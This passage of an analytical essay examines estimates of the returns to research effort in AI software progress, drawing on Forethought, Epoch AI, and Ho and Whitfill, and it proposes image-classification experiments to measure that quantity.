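Forethought uses the 1.4 in its March 2025 report. The report cites the 16-month rate when it describes how fast AI software has been improving, but it bases its estimate of r for vision on the nine-month rate. Forethought then raises its estimate because other kinds of improvement, such as better ways of prompting an AI, multiply the gains from training, and because smarter AI does better research. This gives a range of about 1 to 4. Holding hardware constant lowers the range to between 0.5 and 2.

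In the August 2025 paper, Forethought puts a number on each step.

| Adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI's estimate for computer vision | 1.4 |
| Doubled, because smarter AI is worth more than extra copies | 2.8 |
| Raised for improvements made after the main training run | 4 |
| Lowered because compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Multiplied by 9/16, because the scale of hardware is fixed | 1.7 |
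| Lowered because improvements get harder to find by 2030 | 1.2 |

The 9/16 step replaces the nine-month rate with OpenAI's 16-month rate. Forethought argues that researchers found easy improvements each time bigger computers arrived, and that they would no longer find these if hardware stopped growing. It uses OpenAI's rate to estimate progress without those improvements because OpenAI held the capability constant.

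The argument is sensible, but the number is poorly supported. Holding accuracy constant is different from holding compute constant, and the two rates come from different methods. The uncertainty in the nine-month estimate is large enough to cover the whole gap between them. The ratio may still be informative about scale if the rates differ mostly because Erdil and Besiroglu fitted their equation to large networks, but not if they differ because of chance or errors in the compute estimates. For language models, Forethought's later doubling times of 7 months with growing compute and 13 months with fixed compute give almost the same ratio, but they depend on a long extrapolation, so they support it only weakly.

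The step has a large effect on the forecast because it lowers the central estimate of r from about 2.1 to 1.2. Forethought spreads its estimate evenly on a logarithmic scale, from a third of the central value to three times that value. This gives a 58% chance that r is above 1 with a centre of 1.2, and an 84% chance with a centre of 2.1. The step also affects how long an acceleration could last, because Forethought assumes that r falls steadily as software approaches its limits, which in the central case are 11 orders of magnitude away. r would drop below 1 after a roughly 70-fold improvement in software if it started at 1.2, and after an almost 600,000-fold improvement if it started at 2.1.

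Forethought also estimates r for extra copies alone, in an appendix. It starts again from 1.4, lowers this to about 1 for the step from training to running an AI, then raises it to between 1 and 2 for methods such as distillation and simpler number formats. It concludes that r is still fairly likely to be above 1, but it leaves out all three of the downward adjustments in the table. Omitting the 9/16 adjustment is especially odd, because a fixed-capability rate fits best when the question is how many copies of a given AI can be run. Applying the 9/16 adjustment and the one for experimental compute would reduce the range to between 0.4 and 0.8.

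The two Forethought estimates use the image rates almost the wrong way round. The estimate that includes smarter AI uses the fixed-capability rate, and the estimate for copies alone uses the faster rate from the fitted curves. The first choice can be defended, since fixed hardware does limit what the lab can discover, but the second is hard to justify.

### Whose effort produced the progress?

Estimating r requires pairing progress with the effort that caused it, which can be hard. Erdil and colleagues quote an example from the economist Nicholas Bloom and his co-authors, who wanted to study the falling price of light. Electric generators, compact fluorescent bulbs and LEDs all contributed to the fall, and Bloom and his co-authors dropped the case because they couldn't work out how to count all the relevant research.

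Image classification has the same problem. Pairing the AlexNet series with only the few people who designed small, efficient networks would leave out some of the work behind the 44-fold fall, because people who were mostly trying to set records also contributed to it. Residual connections, for example, came from a large, record-setting network and later helped make ShuffleNet and EfficientNet efficient.

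Counting all vision researchers doesn't necessarily bias r, even if most of them did nothing to reduce the compute needed to match AlexNet's accuracy, because r depends on how fast effort grows, not on its size. If a constant 5% of researchers worked on efficiency, their number would double as often as the whole field, and r would be the same.

The estimate of r is biased when the share of authors working on efficiency changes. A 44-fold fall is about 5.5 halvings. At a doubling every 13 months, the number of authors would have doubled about 6.4 times over the same seven years, and dividing 5.5 by 6.4 gives an r of about 0.85. As an illustration, if the share working on efficiency fell from 20% to 5%, relevant effort would have doubled only 4.4 times, and r would be 1.2. If the share rose from 5% to 20%, r would be 0.65.

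A fixed target is useful for estimating r only as long as people keep working on it. OpenAI's table has no new entries after May 2019, probably because almost nobody was working on the target or reporting results. Taken literally, the gap would mean that thousands of researchers made no progress for six years, which would make r zero.

The count behind the 1.4 has a different problem. Deep learning for vision was a tiny field in 2012, so the number of authors grew very fast from a low base. Erdil and colleagues note that a narrow measure of effort can grow much faster than a broad one when a field is new. Many people were already working on vision without neural networks, and some of the methods that improved image classifiers came from research on neural networks in general. Including these people would probably make measured effort grow more slowly and raise r. Vision also supplied ideas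 to other fields, so an estimate for language models that counts only language researchers has the same problem.

Dividing a measure's growth rate by that of research effort can mislead, even if the measure is well chosen. If a constant number of researchers keep making improvements, their effort has a growth rate of zero, so the division gives an infinite r, although each improvement may be harder to find than the last. A correct estimate has to account for cumulative effort, which is still rising.

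Erdil and colleagues use Stockfish, an open-source chess program, to show how large the error from simple division can be. Stockfish's developers test proposed changes on a shared network of computers, which records the number of tests each day. The program's efficiency grew 55% a year and the number of tests grew 23% a year, so simple division gives an r of 2.4. A model fitted to the full history gives 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. Epoch AI gives this result more weight than the one for vision because the data are much better. The 1.45 that simple division gives for vision could also be far too high, but no similar record exists to check it against.

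### Researchers or their computers

Research effort also includes compute for experiments, which a count of authors doesn't measure. This compute grew quickly during the years that all these estimates cover. If it caused much of the progress, the estimates overstate the researchers' contribution, and adding AI researchers without adding chips would help less than a forecast based on author counts suggests.

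Ho and Whitfill tried to include both, using figures for OpenAI from 2022 to 2025. Spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year, staff about 2.3-fold, and the efficiency of training language models about threefold. They estimated from how labs divide their research budgets that compute accounts for two thirds of research input and people for one third. Combining the growth rates with these weights gives an r of about 0.96.

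That figure applies when people and compute grow together. Under a common assumption in economics, doubling the number of researchers while compute stays fixed multiplies total research input by only 2^(1/3), a 26% increase. The r that matters for the feedback loop is then a third as large, so the vision estimate falls from 1.4 to about 0.5. Ho and Whitfill find that this adjustment brings all their estimates below 1.

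Forethought makes a much smaller correction, from 4 to 3. In its model, researchers and compute count equally. If both had grown at the same rate, holding compute fixed would halve r from 4 to 2, and the remaining steps in the table would then reduce it to about 0.8. Forethought defends the smaller cut by arguing that the most important experiments are nearly as large as the biggest training runs. Those runs grew along with the labs' compute, so the number of important experiments a lab could do didn't rise much. If so, past progress owed less to growing compute than the raw totals suggest.

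This part of the dispute also depends on the difference between catch-up and frontier efficiency. Better software reduces the compute needed for an experiment of a given size, so a lab can run more of them on the same chips. Forethought gives the example of training a GPT-3-sized system on a laptop. If such experiments stay useful, catch-up efficiency increases the effective supply of experiments, and much of the threefold cut disappears. If useful experiments must always be about as large as the best current training run, being able to run more small ones doesn't help much, and Ho and Whitfill's correction holds.

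OpenAI predicted certain properties of GPT-4 from systems trained with less than a thousandth of the compute, which suggests that small experiments can be informative. But with the Chinchilla rule and the growing advantage of Transformers over LSTMs, small runs understated what mattered at larger scales. A lab could learn a good deal from runs of different sizes, but it would still sometimes have to do the large run.

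### Why more historical data may not be enough

Better records would improve these estimates, but Ho and Whitfill doubt that more analysis of existing data can settle r. The available histories don't show what would have happened with a different amount of effort. Erdil and colleagues had yearly data on the American economy from 1948 to 2014 and still couldn't rule out that the number of researchers had no effect on productivity. The two series rose together so steadily that the 67 years of data gave about as much information as three independent observations for estimating β and λ separately.

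The Stockfish data show a statistically significant effect of effort on progress, but developers may run more tests when they see promising ideas, in which case progress also causes effort. The computer vision data give only an average rate of progress, which is not enough to check for either pattern.

The model is also uncertain. Jones designed his equation for economies in which productivity and the number of researchers grow a few percent a year. In an intelligence explosion, the number of AI researchers might grow by orders of magnitude within a few years. Taken literally, the equation allows any amount of progress in five minutes if enough researchers work at once. In practice, experiments take time and some discoveries have to come before others. The economist Phil Trammell has proposed a version that limits how much adding researchers can achieve at a given level of software, but Ho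 and Whitfill note that it is harder to estimate.

They recommend experiments instead. One would give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and compare how much each group improves an algorithm. The budgets would be random because promising projects might otherwise attract more compute, which would distort the result. Others would test whether methods found in small training runs still work in large ones, and how much of the progress comes from better data. They think a large contribution from data would make an intelligence explosion less likely. They don't expect these experiments to resolve everything, because few organisations can pay for the training runs needed to test methods at the frontier.

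### What to measure on images

Trying this in image classification would be relatively cheap. To estimate how many extra copies a lab could run, researchers could extend the AlexNet and ResNet-50 series to 2026 and report the compute needed to run each network as well as to train it. They should list distilled networks separately, since these help show how many copies a lab can run but are weaker evidence of whether it can train a better network.

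To estimate the rate for smarter AI, someone could take the best published methods of 2012, 2015, 2019 and 2022, tune each well, and train it on the same photographs at several fixed compute budgets. This would show how fast efficiency improved at each budget. If the rates were about equal, the choice between catch-up and frontier efficiency would matter little for r, and the dispute over the nine-month and 16-month estimates would mostly be about measurement error. If efficiency improved faster at larger budgets, a forecaster should use the rate at the budget closest to the lab's largest run for smarter AI, and a fixed-accuracy inference rate for copies.

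These runs would measure only progress. To estimate r, researchers also need a record of the effort behind it. A speedrun could supply one if entrants logged their failed attempts, working hours and experimental compute. Organisers could assign some teams more people and others more chips. AI research agents might be convenient entrants, because an organiser can set their number and compute budget exactly. Organisers could also compare many copies of a weaker agent with a few copies of a stronger one, giving each group equal compute, to test Forethought's guess that doubling effective training compute is worth quadrupling the number of copies.
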